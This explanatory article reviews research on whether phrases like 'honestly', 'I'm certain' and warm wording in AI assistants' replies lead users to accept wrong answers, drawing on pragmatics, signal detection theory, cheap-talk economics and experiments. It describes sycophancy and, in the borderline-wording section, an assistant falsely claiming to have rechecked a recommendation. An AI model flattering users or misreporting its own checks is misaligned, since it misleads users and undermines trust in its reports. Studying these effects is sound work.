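# Do credibility-signalling phrases in AI assistants' replies make users over-rely on them?

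## What counts as a credibility-signalling phrase, and what counts as over-reliance

Credibility-signalling phrases encourage users to believe an answer without giving a reason or evidence for it. For example, an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini may open with "honestly", say that it is "certain", or tell the user that it understands how frustrating the problem must be. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study whether such phrases change what people do with the answers, and especially whether they lead people to accept wrong ones, which the field calls over-reliance. The findings matter to the companies that build assistants, because they write style guidelines for their models and could tell them to leave the phrases out.

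### One answer in five wordings

Suppose a user asks how long sunlight takes to reach Earth. An assistant could give the same answer in any of these forms.

| Wording | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Plain assertion | Sunlight takes about 8 minutes and 20 seconds to reach Earth. |
| Sincerity phrase | Honestly, sunlight takes about 8 minutes and 20 seconds to reach Earth. |
| Confidence phrase | I'm certain that sunlight takes about 8 minutes and 20 seconds to reach Earth. |
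| Hedge | I'm not sure, but sunlight takes about 8 minutes and 20 seconds to reach Earth. |
| Warmth | It's so annoying when a number like that slips your mind, and I'm happy to help. Sunlight takes about 8 minutes and 20 seconds to reach Earth. |

A sincerity phrase, such as "genuinely" or "to be frank", vouches for the speaker's own honesty. A confidence phrase, such as "definitely", expresses high certainty, while a hedge, such as "I think", expresses less. A plain assertion uses neither. Warmth is friendly, caring or empathetic wording. It is easy to confuse with sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. An assistant can comfort a user and then correct her, which is warm but not sycophantic. Telling a user that her wrong guess is right is sycophantic even if the wording is cold.

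Sincerity phrases, confidence phrases and warmth might make users believe an answer more than is warranted, while a hedge might make them believe it less. The plain version is the baseline for comparison. Warmth fits the definition least well, since an assistant that says "I'm happy to help" is hardly asking to be believed. Only experiments can show whether warmth increases belief anyway.

None of the five versions gives the user any grounds for believing the figure. The assistant could have explained that the Sun is about 150 million kilometres away and light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, and that dividing the distance by the speed gives 500 seconds. The user can check that calculation. If the assistant had wrongly said five minutes, it could still have added "honestly", but a calculation would either have exposed the mistake or contained an error the user could find. A link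 to an observatory's page or a stated reason also gives the user something to check, though either may be wrong or even invented.

A confidence phrase can still be informative. If an assistant wrote "I'm certain" only when it was nearly always right, users would be right to take the phrase into account. The match between a speaker's expressed confidence and how often they are right is called calibration. It can only be measured over many answers, so a user cannot judge it from a single reply.

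"Research suggests", with no study named, counts as a credibility-signalling phrase because it invokes evidence without identifying any. "According to the 2021 census" does not count, even without a link, because a reader knows what to look up. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges from two public collections of real conversations, in which an assistant made a checkable claim and the user replied to it. Language invoking research, experts or reports appeared in 31.9% of the assistants' replies, and a web address in 1.33%. The first figure is too high, because only about two thirds of the matches in a small hand check were genuine. After correcting for this, such language was still about sixteen times as common as web addresses. The saved transcripts may also lack source panels that users saw on screen, so the second figure may understate how often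 users were shown sources.

### Borderline wording

"I checked this twice" resembles a confidence phrase and probably works on readers like one, but it is a factual claim about something the assistant did. If the assistant ran no searches, the claim is false, and softer wording would not make it true. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) included false claims of this kind in an experiment. An assistant recommended a restaurant that broke one of the user's stated requirements, such as a low price, and said it had rechecked that requirement and confirmed that the restaurant met it. The researchers call such an account "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence". It becomes evidence when the user can see how the assistant checked and what it found.

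"I think" is also hard to classify because it doesn't always express doubt. It does in "I think the shop closes at six", but in "I think your second paragraph is the strongest" it introduces an opinion or politely softens one, and the speaker may have no doubts. When building their word lists, Biswas and Lin dropped the bare word "think" as a marker of uncertainty because it so often expressed none. A rough test is to replace "I think" with "probably". "The shop probably closes at six" keeps the meaning, but "your second paragraph is probably the strongest" turns a judgement into a guess. Any count of how often assistants hedge depends on how such phrases are classified.

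The plain assertion is the most difficult case because it may not be neutral. People tend to interpret a statement with no marker of certainty as confident, according to Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. If so, deleting "definitely" from an answer may change less than one would expect. To show what a confidence phrase itself adds, an experiment has to compare it with the plain version, because a difference between "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure, but" could come entirely from the hedge making people less willing to rely on the answer.

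### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust is a user's attitude towards an assistant, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with an answer, whether she accepts, checks or rejects it. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and is measured as the share of wrong answers that users accept. Under-reliance means rejecting a right answer, and is measured as the share of right answers that users reject. A student who copies the wrong answer, "five minutes", into her homework has over-relied, even if she rates the assistant's trustworthiness two out of seven. A classmate who rejects the right answer, 8 minutes and 20 seconds, has under-relied.

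Suppose a friendlier style raises an assistant's average trust rating from four to five. That increase alone doesn't show over-reliance. The rating covers the assistant as a whole, so it doesn't measure whether users came to trust its right answers more or its wrong ones, and if they had been too suspicious before, the increase could be an improvement. Users may also trust an assistant more without accepting more of its answers. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or a person's confidence in their own judgement also affects the decision. For example, someone with a deadline in ten minutes may follow an assistant she distrusts.

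Several studies have found that trust in an AI system and reliance on it can differ. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, partly because social barriers made the experts harder to approach. This finding comes from interviews and from students thinking aloud, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how common it is. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions, cites earlier experiments in which a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust and found that only trust in the assistant's competence predicted whether participants relied on it in their decision. A phrase that makes an assistant seem kind could therefore raise a trust score without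 making users rely on the assistant more.

Ratings often do track behaviour. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with either an AI or a human adviser. Participants rated the AI advisers as more reliable and were persuaded by them more often (83% of the time against 65%). Ratings and behaviour matched less closely among the human advisers. Participants rated those who had always argued for the right answer as less mistaken and less deceptive than those who had done so half the time, but followed them barely more often on the last question (51% against 45%, a gap that chance could easily produce).

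Some questionnaires ask about behaviour directly, which makes it harder to separate measures of attitude from measures of behaviour. For example, "intended reliance" in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) is a participant's stated willingness to use a system for later decisions. This is a prediction of one's own behaviour, and it has most of the weaknesses of a trust rating. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that did measure behaviour and concluded that impressions such as trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately.

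The same review found no consensus on how to score the behaviour. Ten of the 22 studies count any wrong advice that a person ends up following as over-reliance. Another ten look only at cases where the person's own first answer differed from the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the narrower line: a person over-relies if she starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches to it. The two approaches part ways over a user who already believed that sunlight takes five minutes and then reads "five minutes" from an assistant. She finishes with a wrong answer, but the assistant did not put it into her head. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the same objection to simple agreement rates, which cannot separate reliance from coincidence. (In live conversations nobody records a first answer at all, which is one reason they propose other measures for deployed systems.)

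The broad measure is usually adequate for questions about wording if researchers randomly assign who sees the phrase. Users who already held the wrong belief will then be about as common in the group that reads "I'm certain" as in the group that reads the plain version. They raise the acceptance rate in both groups by a similar amount, so they have little effect on the difference between them. The broad measure cannot support an absolute claim, such as that an assistant misled 60% of its users.

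### When more acceptance helps

A phrase that makes people accept more wrong answers will often make them accept more right ones too, so their overall accuracy may rise or fall. Schoeffer and colleagues analyse this for tasks with two options, where rejecting a wrong recommendation means choosing the right one. In their example, an AI system is right in seven decisions out of ten, and a person accepts seven of its ten recommendations. The person's final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven she accepts. Accepting seven at random would give an expected accuracy of 58%. Accepting all ten would raise that to 70%, even though she would be no better at telling good recommendations from bad.

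Questions put to an assistant usually have more than two possible answers. A user who rightly rejects "five minutes" still has to find the correct figure. Final accuracy, the share of questions on which the user ends up with the right answer, is then

p[a_R + (1 − a_R)q] + (1 − p)(1 − a_W)q

Here p is the share of the assistant's answers that are right, a_R is the share of right answers that users accept, a_W is the share of wrong answers that users accept (the measure of over-reliance), and q is the user's accuracy after rejecting an answer. The first half of the formula covers questions the assistant gets right, where the user can be right by accepting the answer, or by rejecting it and then succeeding alone with probability q. The second half covers questions the assistant gets wrong, where the user can be right only by rejecting the answer and then succeeding alone. Using the same q in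 both halves is a simplification, because a person who has just rejected a right answer may well do worse than one who has just rejected a wrong one.

In an invented example, users accept 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones when the reply has no credibility-signalling phrase. With one, they accept 90% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones. After rejecting an answer, users find the right one half the time (q = 50%).

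The phrase raises over-reliance from 60% to 68% whether the assistant is right 80% or 50% of the time. It raises final accuracy from 78.0% to 79.2% in the first case and lowers it from 56.3% to 55.5% in the second.

The phrase helps users on average if more than about 62% of the assistant's answers are right, and harms them if fewer are. In every 100 right answers, the phrase leads users to accept five more. Users would have got half of those right without it, so the gain is 2.5. In every 100 wrong answers, it leads users to accept eight more, of which they would otherwise have got half right, so the loss is 4. If p is the share of the assistant's answers that are right, gain and loss balance when 2.5p = 4(1 − p), which puts the turning point at about 62%.

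The 62% break-even depends heavily on the user. It rises to about 86% for an expert who finds the right answer 80% of the time after rejecting the assistant's, because accepting a wrong answer usually stops her from finding the right one. It drops to about 29% for a novice who finds the right answer 20% of the time. The same phrase in the same assistant could therefore help a novice and harm an expert.

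A phrase can raise average accuracy and still do harm, because the formula weights every question equally even though some mistakes are more serious than others. Accepting a wrong drug dose can do far more damage than needlessly double-checking a right one. Over-reliance is therefore worth reporting separately, as long as under-reliance is reported too. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI system that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the system itself performed well or badly. Reporting only the first result would have made the design look like a success. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting people's responses to right and wrong outputs separately.

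### More trusting of everything, or worse at spotting errors

Two phrases could raise over-reliance by the same amount for different reasons. One might make users more willing to accept anything the assistant tells them, while the other might weaken their error detection, the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, measures these two effects separately.

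The theory pictures the user as forming an impression of how plausible each answer is. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap, and the user accepts whatever clears a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. Response bias, written c, describes where the user has set the threshold; a negative value means a low threshold and a general readiness to accept. Both come straight from the acceptance rates:

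d′ = z(a_R) − z(a_W)

c = −½[z(a_R) + z(a_W)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the invented example, when the phrase is absent, z is 1.036 for right answers and 0.253 for wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.78. With the phrase, sensitivity is almost the same, at 0.81, but response bias goes from −0.64 to −0.87, so users have become more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

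The last row of the table below adds a second invented phrase, which leaves the acceptance of right answers where it was.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) | Final accuracy at p = 80% | Final accuracy at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 | 78.0% | 56.3% |
| Phrase that makes users more trusting of everything | 90% | 68% | 0.81 | −0.87 | 79.2% | 55.5% |
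| Phrase that makes users worse at spotting errors | 85% | 68% | 0.57 | −0.75 | 77.2% | 54.3% |

A phrase that makes users worse at spotting errors in this way lowers final accuracy unless the assistant is never wrong. The two phrases would look the same in an experiment that showed participants only wrong answers, because both raise acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 68%.

With the first phrase, the gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 25 points to 22, which suggests a slight loss of discernment, but d′ rises slightly, which suggests a gain. The measures disagree because percentages bunch together as they approach 100, and d′ corrects for this by assuming that plausibility follows bell curves of equal width. A small change in sensitivity is weak evidence when its direction depends on the measure used. The drop caused by the second phrase appears on both measures.

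Wording can shift a reviewer's threshold for accepting recommendations without affecting its ability to catch bad ones, at least when the reviewer is an AI model. Chen and colleagues had five AI models review recommendations accompanied by accounts, in varying detail, of how the assistant had checked its work. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail, partly because the evidence against each bad recommendation was always in view. But as the accounts grew longer, the share of good recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. This is the opposite of the effect one would fear in human readers, who might accept too much.

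People's baseline response to AI advice may also be very different from that of the users in the invented example. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfake videos. When the AI's advice conflicted with a person's own judgement, people took the advice only 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. They were therefore poor at telling good advice from bad (a sensitivity of about 0.43) and reluctant to take any (a response bias of about +0.63), although the AI was right 77% of the time overall. These figures don't apply directly to chat assistants, because the AI advisers mostly gave a label or a probability rather than conversing, and because the figures exclude cases where the person and the AI already agreed. Still,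 they mean we can't take for granted that people accept too much of what an AI system tells them.

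## Sincerity phrases: does saying "honestly" make a speaker more believable?

Adding "honestly" to an answer could raise or lower a listener's belief in it. She may believe it more because the speaker has vouched for it, or she may wonder why he felt the need to and whether to doubt everything he said without the word.

### Why the phrase might backfire

The suspicious reaction follows from a theory of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1975. Grice held that listeners assume speakers are cooperating with them, and that cooperative speakers follow a few unspoken rules. They don't say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for (the maxim of quality), and they give as much information as the listener needs and no more (the maxim of quantity). Psychologists have since taken up the idea, including Schwarz (1993), who used such tacit assumptions in *Judgement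 in a social context* as a starting point for studying how social context affects people's judgements.

Suppose a colleague says, "Honestly, the meeting is at three." His listener had already assumed he was telling the truth, so "honestly" adds nothing and seems to break Grice's maxim of quantity. But she also assumes he is cooperating, so she looks for a reason he said it. He might have said it because he is not always honest, or because people often lie about this meeting. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature, meaning something the speaker doesn't state but the listener must infer to make sense of what he said.

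The argument changes when the listener already has doubts. Customers don't take a used-car dealer's honesty for granted, so when he says, "Honestly, the gearbox is fine," he is responding to a worry they already have. They needn't search for a hidden meaning, though they needn't believe him either. Grice's maxims therefore predict suspicion mainly where nobody had questioned the speaker's honesty, and the phrase may work as intended where people had.

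One experiment fits the prediction that vouching for something arouses suspicion. Gruenfeld and Wyer (1992), in *Semantics and pragmatics of social influence*, had people read statements, supposedly from newspapers or reference books, that affirmed or denied propositions. Affirming something readers already assumed was true made them believe it less (a "boomerang effect"), and denying something they already assumed was false made them believe it more, perhaps because they wondered who had been claiming it. The statements vouched for facts, not for anyone's honesty, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about "honestly".

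### What people use "to be honest" for

In *To Be Honest*, Edwards and Fasulo (2006) examined phrases such as "to be honest" and "honest to God" in ordinary phone calls and, for comparison, in police interrogations. They concentrated on two uses.

Speakers sometimes use honesty phrases in answers that go against what the question invited, such as turning down an invitation. Conversation analysts call these dispreferred answers. The phrase introduces what the speaker thinks, knows or prefers, which explains why she can't give the expected answer. For example, if a friend asks her to pick a restaurant, she might reply that, to be honest, she doesn't know the area.

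The other use is in evaluations, such as "to be honest, I found the film slow". The phrase marks the opinion as the speaker's own and leaves room for the other person to offer theirs. In both uses the speaker vouches for her sincerity about her own mind, not for the truth of some outside fact. Edwards and Fasulo conclude that people use honesty phrases to claim sincerity and independence when a listener might expect a conventional or self-interested answer. For example, a dinner guest is expected to praise the food, so he might add "to be honest" to show the host that he means it.

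The phrases also soften bad news. Loughborough University's *Is honesty the best policy* (2019) lists "to be honest" alongside "I'm afraid" and "I'm sorry" as ways to reduce the impact of an unwelcome assessment. A speaker can therefore use a sincerity phrase both to vouch for an opinion and to warn that the listener may not like it.

An assistant that writes "Honestly, your second paragraph is weaker than your first" uses the word much as people do on the phone. "Honestly, sunlight takes about 8 minutes and 20 seconds to reach Earth" is odder, because the figure isn't unwelcome and nobody would misstate it to be polite. Grice's argument predicts suspicion in this second case, although a reader who sees the word often enough may simply stop noticing it.

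### Experiments on credibility

The most relevant experiments come from marketing research. In *We'll Be Honest, This Won't Be the Best Article You'll Ever Read*, Hamilton, Vohs and McGill (2014) tested phrases people use to soften criticism. Only one of their five experiments used an honesty phrase. In it, 68 Americans recruited online read a customer's review of a television. The reviewer praised the price and the picture, then complained about blurring and a missing audio output. For some participants, the complaint began with "I've got to be honest, though". The researchers also told some participants to look for ulterior motives as they read. All participants then rated the reviewer's credibility and likability from 1 to 7.

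Among participants who had no such instruction, the phrase raised credibility from 4.4 to 5.2 and likability from 4.4 to 5.7. The evidence for the credibility increase is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper gives a p-value below 0.01, but its test statistic, t(30) = 2.04, corresponds to about 0.05. Combining both groups gives stronger evidence, with a p-value of about 0.014.

Among participants looking for ulterior motives, the phrase lost almost all its effect on likability (from 4.9 to 5.0) but kept most of its effect on credibility (from 4.6 to 5.2). The researchers had expected this, because readers can easily spot an attempt to be polite and correct for it, but may not notice that the same phrase makes the speaker seem credible. But with about 17 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish whether suspicion weakens the effect on credibility.

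Phrases that don't mention honesty worked about as well in the other experiments that used seven-point ratings.

| Phrase before the criticism | Product | Rating of the speaker | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've got to be honest, though" | Television | Credible | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| "Don't get me wrong" | Drinks cooler | Credible | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| "I don't want to be difficult, but" or "I still think it's great, but" (in Dutch) | Phone | Discerning | 4.4 | 5.4 |

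The products and participants differed, so the close match is partly luck. Still, if "I've got to be honest" worked by vouching for the truth, we would expect it to do better than "Don't get me wrong". Even saying "God bless it" made a car owner more credible when she admitted that her radio and air conditioning wouldn't run together. In Chicago Booth's *Ann L. McGill Doesn't Want to Be Mean*, McGill explains that listeners have to decide whether a critic is just venting, and that these phrases signal "I am not a crank".

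Readers may also find a speaker more credible without giving more weight to what she says. In the last experiment, 125 students read a review of a luxury watch whose band could pinch. Those who saw the complaint introduced with "I don't want to be mean, but" were willing to pay $135.58 on average, compared with $94.67 for those who saw it without the phrase. The phrase seems to have softened the complaint, since students who took it more seriously would have offered less. If an assistant begins its criticism of a business plan with "I'll be honest", the user might similarly think well of the assistant but worry too little about the plan.

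The phrase in the watch review also made the brand seem more sincere but no more competent. In *Personalized to Persuade*, only trust in competence predicted reliance, so if a sincerity phrase affects ratings of an assistant in the same way, it might have little effect on reliance.

Another marketing experiment, *This is a sponsored blog post, but all opinions are my own* (Hwang and Jeong, 2016), compared blog posts that didn't mention sponsorship, posts that disclosed it, and posts that disclosed it and added that the opinions were honest. The plain disclosure made the source less credible. Adding the honesty note removed this effect, and the pattern was stronger among readers who were sceptical of review blogs. The result fits Grice's theory, because the disclosure had given readers a reason to question the blogger's honesty and the note addressed it. But the note only prevented a loss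 of credibility, which is a more modest effect than making an already trusted source more credible.

In a master's thesis, Nordmann tested similar wording on Instagram with 255 people and found that the position of the notice also mattered. People thought less of the influencer when a plain sponsorship notice appeared above the picture than when it was below.

Some advice for public speakers is much more negative about these phrases. PRmoment's *Top 10 phrases to avoid* cites a survey by a coaching organisation in which "honestly" and "trust me" caused "instant distrust" when politicians and business leaders said them. According to Seliger's *What we signal when we speak*, the psychologist James Pennebaker considers such phrases a form of dishonesty, but Seliger replies that they are often just a tactful warning. A survey like this records how people think they react, which may differ from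 how they do react. Both findings could also be right, since a phrase might help an anonymous customer complain about a television but hurt a politician defending his record.

None of these experiments measured over-reliance. The reviews were invented and had no right answer, so participants could not accept a wrong one.

### When a free phrase carries information

Whether people should believe a speaker who says "honestly" is a separate question from whether they do. Economists approach it through the theory of cheap talk, which deals with messages that the speaker loses nothing by sending and the listener can't verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

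Suppose a seller knows a car's quality, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and wants the buyer to think it is 0.1 better than it is. If the buyer took the seller's figure at face value, the seller would add 0.1. A buyer who knows this would subtract 0.1, which would give the seller a reason to add more. The buyer therefore can't trust an exact figure, but can trust a rough statement. In Crawford and Sobel's worked example, the seller can credibly convey at most whether the quality is above or below 0.3. After "below", the buyer's best guess is 0.15, and after "above" it is 0.65. A seller whose car is exactly 0.3 would like the buyer to guess 0.4, which is midway between the two, so either statement suits him equally well. Sellers of worse cars prefer "below" and sellers of better cars prefer "above", so both have reason to tell the truth.

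How much the buyer can learn from what the seller says depends on how far their interests differ. The buyer learns nothing if the seller wants the buyer to overestimate the quality by 0.25 or more. A seller who wants no overestimate can simply report the true quality, so words alone can be informative between people who want the same outcome.

A seller who exaggerates can say "honestly" as easily as one who doesn't. If buyers trusted sellers more for saying it, exaggerators would say it too, and it would stop distinguishing honest sellers from dishonest ones. A warranty is a better signal because it costs the seller of a bad car more than the seller of a good one.

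An assistant needn't have any wish to deceive for its phrases to be uninformative. What matters is how often a phrase appears in right answers compared with wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an answer containing the phrase is right is

pr / [pr + (1 − p)w]

As before, p is the share of the assistant's answers that are right. The new terms are r, the share of right answers that contain the phrase, and w, the share of wrong answers that contain it. The example in the table is an invented assistant that gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right.

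| Share of right answers with "honestly" (r) | Share of wrong answers with "honestly" (w) | Right answers with the word | Wrong answers with the word | Chance that an answer with the word is right | Chance that an answer without it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 10% | 160 | 20 | 89% | 78% |
| 10% | 20% | 80 | 40 | 67% | 82% |

If an assistant says "honestly" at the same rate in right and wrong answers, the word carries no information about accuracy, and a user should treat answers with and without it alike. If the assistant uses it twice as often in right answers, the word is a reason for more confidence, or for less if it appears twice as often in wrong ones.

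The harm comes when users misjudge the rates. Suppose the rates are equal, but a user believes the word is twice as common in right answers. When she sees it, she will put the chance that the answer is right at 89% instead of 80%. If she normally checks any answer she thinks has less than an 85% chance of being right, she will over-rely on the assistant, because she will stop checking the 100 answers that contain the word, 20 of which are wrong. A suspicious user who believes the word is twice as common in wrong answers will put the chance at 67%, and may under-rely on the assistant by rejecting some of the 80 right answers.

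*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a philosophical account of honesty, similarly distinguishes winning trust from deserving it. It defines acting honestly as giving the other person objective reasons for trust, meaning facts that a well-informed and well-meaning bystander would mention when advising her. Winning her trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting honestly. By this standard, a word that appears equally often in right and wrong answers gives a user no reason to trust the answer, even if it persuades her.

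A developer could estimate r and w for its own model by counting the phrase in replies to questions with known answers. This would be harder for opinions and feedback, which often have no agreed answer to check against and are likely where people find "honestly" most natural.

### When the speaker is an AI

A speaker who says "honestly" claims not to be lying, but can still be mistaken. So even if an assistant only used the word truthfully, it would be limited evidence that an answer was right. Suppose an assistant gives 100 factual answers and 20 are wrong, 19 because it has the facts wrong and one because it tells the user what she wants to hear. If it used "honestly" in every answer except the sycophantic one, about 81% of the answers with the word would be right (80 out of 99), barely more than the 80% for all answers.

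Now suppose the assistant gives feedback on 100 pieces of writing and again gets 20 wrong, but 15 of the 20 are sycophantic. If "honestly" appeared in every response except those 15, a response containing it would have a 94% chance of being right (80 out of 85). The word can therefore help or mislead users most when they suspect that the assistant is flattering them. An assistant can write "honestly, this is excellent" about a poor essay as easily as about a good one.

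People who say "honestly" also take a risk. A friend who swears that a story is true may lose the friendship if it turns out he made it up. An assistant has no friendship to lose, and although users can switch to another product, they are unlikely to do so because of one word.

Users may not attribute sincerity to an AI. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) measured brain responses to irony that participants believed came from an AI. These responses were smaller in people who considered the AI more sincere. This suggests that how sincere people think an AI is is connected with how they process its words, but the finding is a correlation and doesn't show whether anyone would accept a wrong answer.

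Research on messages that people write with AI help tests more directly whether AI involvement makes sincere-sounding words less informative. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked participants to imagine that a friend, John, had worked with them on a neighbourhood event and then sent them a message. ChatGPT had written every message, but only some carried a label disclosing AI help, so the two versions differed only in the label.

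In the first study, 119 people read an apology or a message blaming them for the event's failure. They rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write like John. The researchers divided the warm-person rating by the sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means the message fits both kinds of person equally well, so it is not evidence of warmth, just as "honestly" is not evidence that an answer is right if it appears at the same rate in right and wrong answers. The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, so the label removed all of its value as evidence of warmth. The blaming message rose from 0.39 to 0.50, but chance could explain the change.

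The second study added messages in which John gave thanks or bragged, and asked 280 people to rate his warmth out of 7. The label lowered his rating from 5.59 to 4.76 when he gave thanks and from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologised. His rating rose slightly when he bragged or blamed, by amounts that chance could produce. A general dislike of AI help should have lowered his rating for all four messages. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label makes a message weaker evidence of the sender's character, whether the message is kind or unkind. They suggest that people see the effort of finding one's own words as a sign of real feeling, and that AI help removes that effort. When asked why John had used AI, participants mostly thought that he needed help expressing himself. Only 9 of the 145 reasons they gave concerned bad character.

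Users know they are talking to an AI, so an assistant's replies in effect always carry the AI label. If the finding carried over, users would treat "honestly" from an assistant as close to meaningless, and the word would do less to reassure them or make them suspicious. But there are good reasons not to apply the finding directly. John is a person with feelings, and the label made it harder to tell what they were. An assistant's message has no such person behind it, and the user may treat the assistant itself as the speaker. The participants also judged John's warmth rather than whether a claim was true, and they responded to a written scenario without having to act on anything.

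People can be persuaded by a source they trust less. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which arguments presented as AI-generated persuaded people as much as arguments presented as human-written, even though participants rated the AI source as less trustworthy. A user might disregard "honestly" as a sign of an assistant's character but still accept the answer that follows it.

### No direct test yet

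To test whether sincerity phrases cause over-reliance, researchers would have to show people right and wrong answers from an assistant, with and without a word such as "honestly" or "genuinely", and record which answers people accept. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, though one could have been missed because the relevant research is scattered across several fields. In a brief summary of controlled experiments on how presentation affects people's responses to AI advice, Biswas and Lin mention work on uncertainty language, explanations and citations, but none on sincerity phrases.

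Records of real conversations can't easily fill the gap. Biswas and Lin point out that these records contain what a user typed next, but usually not what she believed or did afterwards. Assistants may also use "honestly" more in feedback than in factual answers, so a difference in how users respond could come from the kind of question rather than the word.

No measured effect on over-reliance yet supports a rule against "honestly", such as Anthropic's for its Claude models. The indirect evidence doesn't show whether the word would increase or reduce over-reliance. It gives more reason to expect an increase in belief when an assistant comments on a user's own work, where she may already suspect flattery, than when it states a fact she had no reason to think it would lie about.

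## Confident speakers: what research on human advice and testimony shows

Psychologists have studied confident speakers far more than speakers who say "honestly". Most of their experiments involve financial advisers, courtroom witnesses or other people whose claims a listener must accept or reject. The results give some idea of how users might respond when an AI assistant says "I'm certain".

### The confidence heuristic

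People tend to assume that a confident speaker knows more than a hesitant one. Psychologists call this shortcut the confidence heuristic. It works well when confident people are right more often. A passer-by who says "definitely left" probably knows the town better than one who says "left, maybe". But as Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) note in *Cheap talk and credibility*, some studies have found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy, and others have found none.

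To test whether people follow confidence even when it is unrelated to accuracy, researchers have to vary confidence while keeping accuracy the same. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, did this in three experiments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. Both advisers always predicted the same direction, but one was 15 percentage points more confident. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the extreme adviser gave it 80%. Each adviser predicted 18 of 24 stocks correctly.

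Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the extreme adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early announcement of the research. Students also thought he knew more. In the third experiment, his confidence led them to overestimate how many predictions he had got right compared with his rival.

The preference may not come entirely from a shortcut. The extreme adviser's figure was closer to what happened on the 18 stocks that both advisers got right and further away on only six, so a student who compared the two stock by stock would have found him closer three quarters of the time. That comparison makes him look better than he was, because it leaves out how much further off he was on those six. It also explains less well why the students wrongly believed he had picked the right direction more often.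 The students were choosing whom to hire, so the experiments don't show how many wrong predictions they would have acted on.

Speakers don't always gain credibility by sounding more confident. *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009) found that expert witnesses were most credible when moderately confident. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who tend to think reflectively considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. People may also welcome uncertainty expressed as a number. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes experiments by Gaertig and Simmons in which two advisers predicted baseball results. Participants were more likely to prefer the second adviser when he gave a team's percentage chance of winning than when he only named a winner.

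### Powerful and powerless speech

Courtroom researchers have looked more closely at wording. Erickson, Lind and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 1978, and *The Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) appears to describe the same one. The team had recorded more than 150 hours of criminal trials in North Carolina and noticed that poor and less educated witnesses often spoke in a style the researchers called "powerless", which combined hedges, hesitations such as "uh", polite forms such as "sir", a questioning intonation, and intensifiers such as "very" and "definitely". Asked how long she had waited for an ambulance, a powerful speaker would say "Twenty minutes", while a powerless speaker might say "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes."

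Actors recorded the same testimony in both styles, and 96 students each heard one recording and rated the witness from −5 to +5.

| Rating | Woman, powerful style | Woman, powerless style | Man, powerful style | Man, powerless style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |

The powerless style lowered every rating, but we can't tell from the experiment which of its features were responsible. The woman's powerless recording had 22 hedges, 73 hesitations and 35 intensifiers, while her powerful one had 2 hedges, 13 hesitations and no intensifiers. Intensifiers include confidence phrases such as "definitely", so the more credible witnesses left such phrases out. Conley and colleagues suggest that a speaker who overuses intensifiers may seem not to mean what she says without them,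 much as "honestly" might cast doubt on everything said without it.

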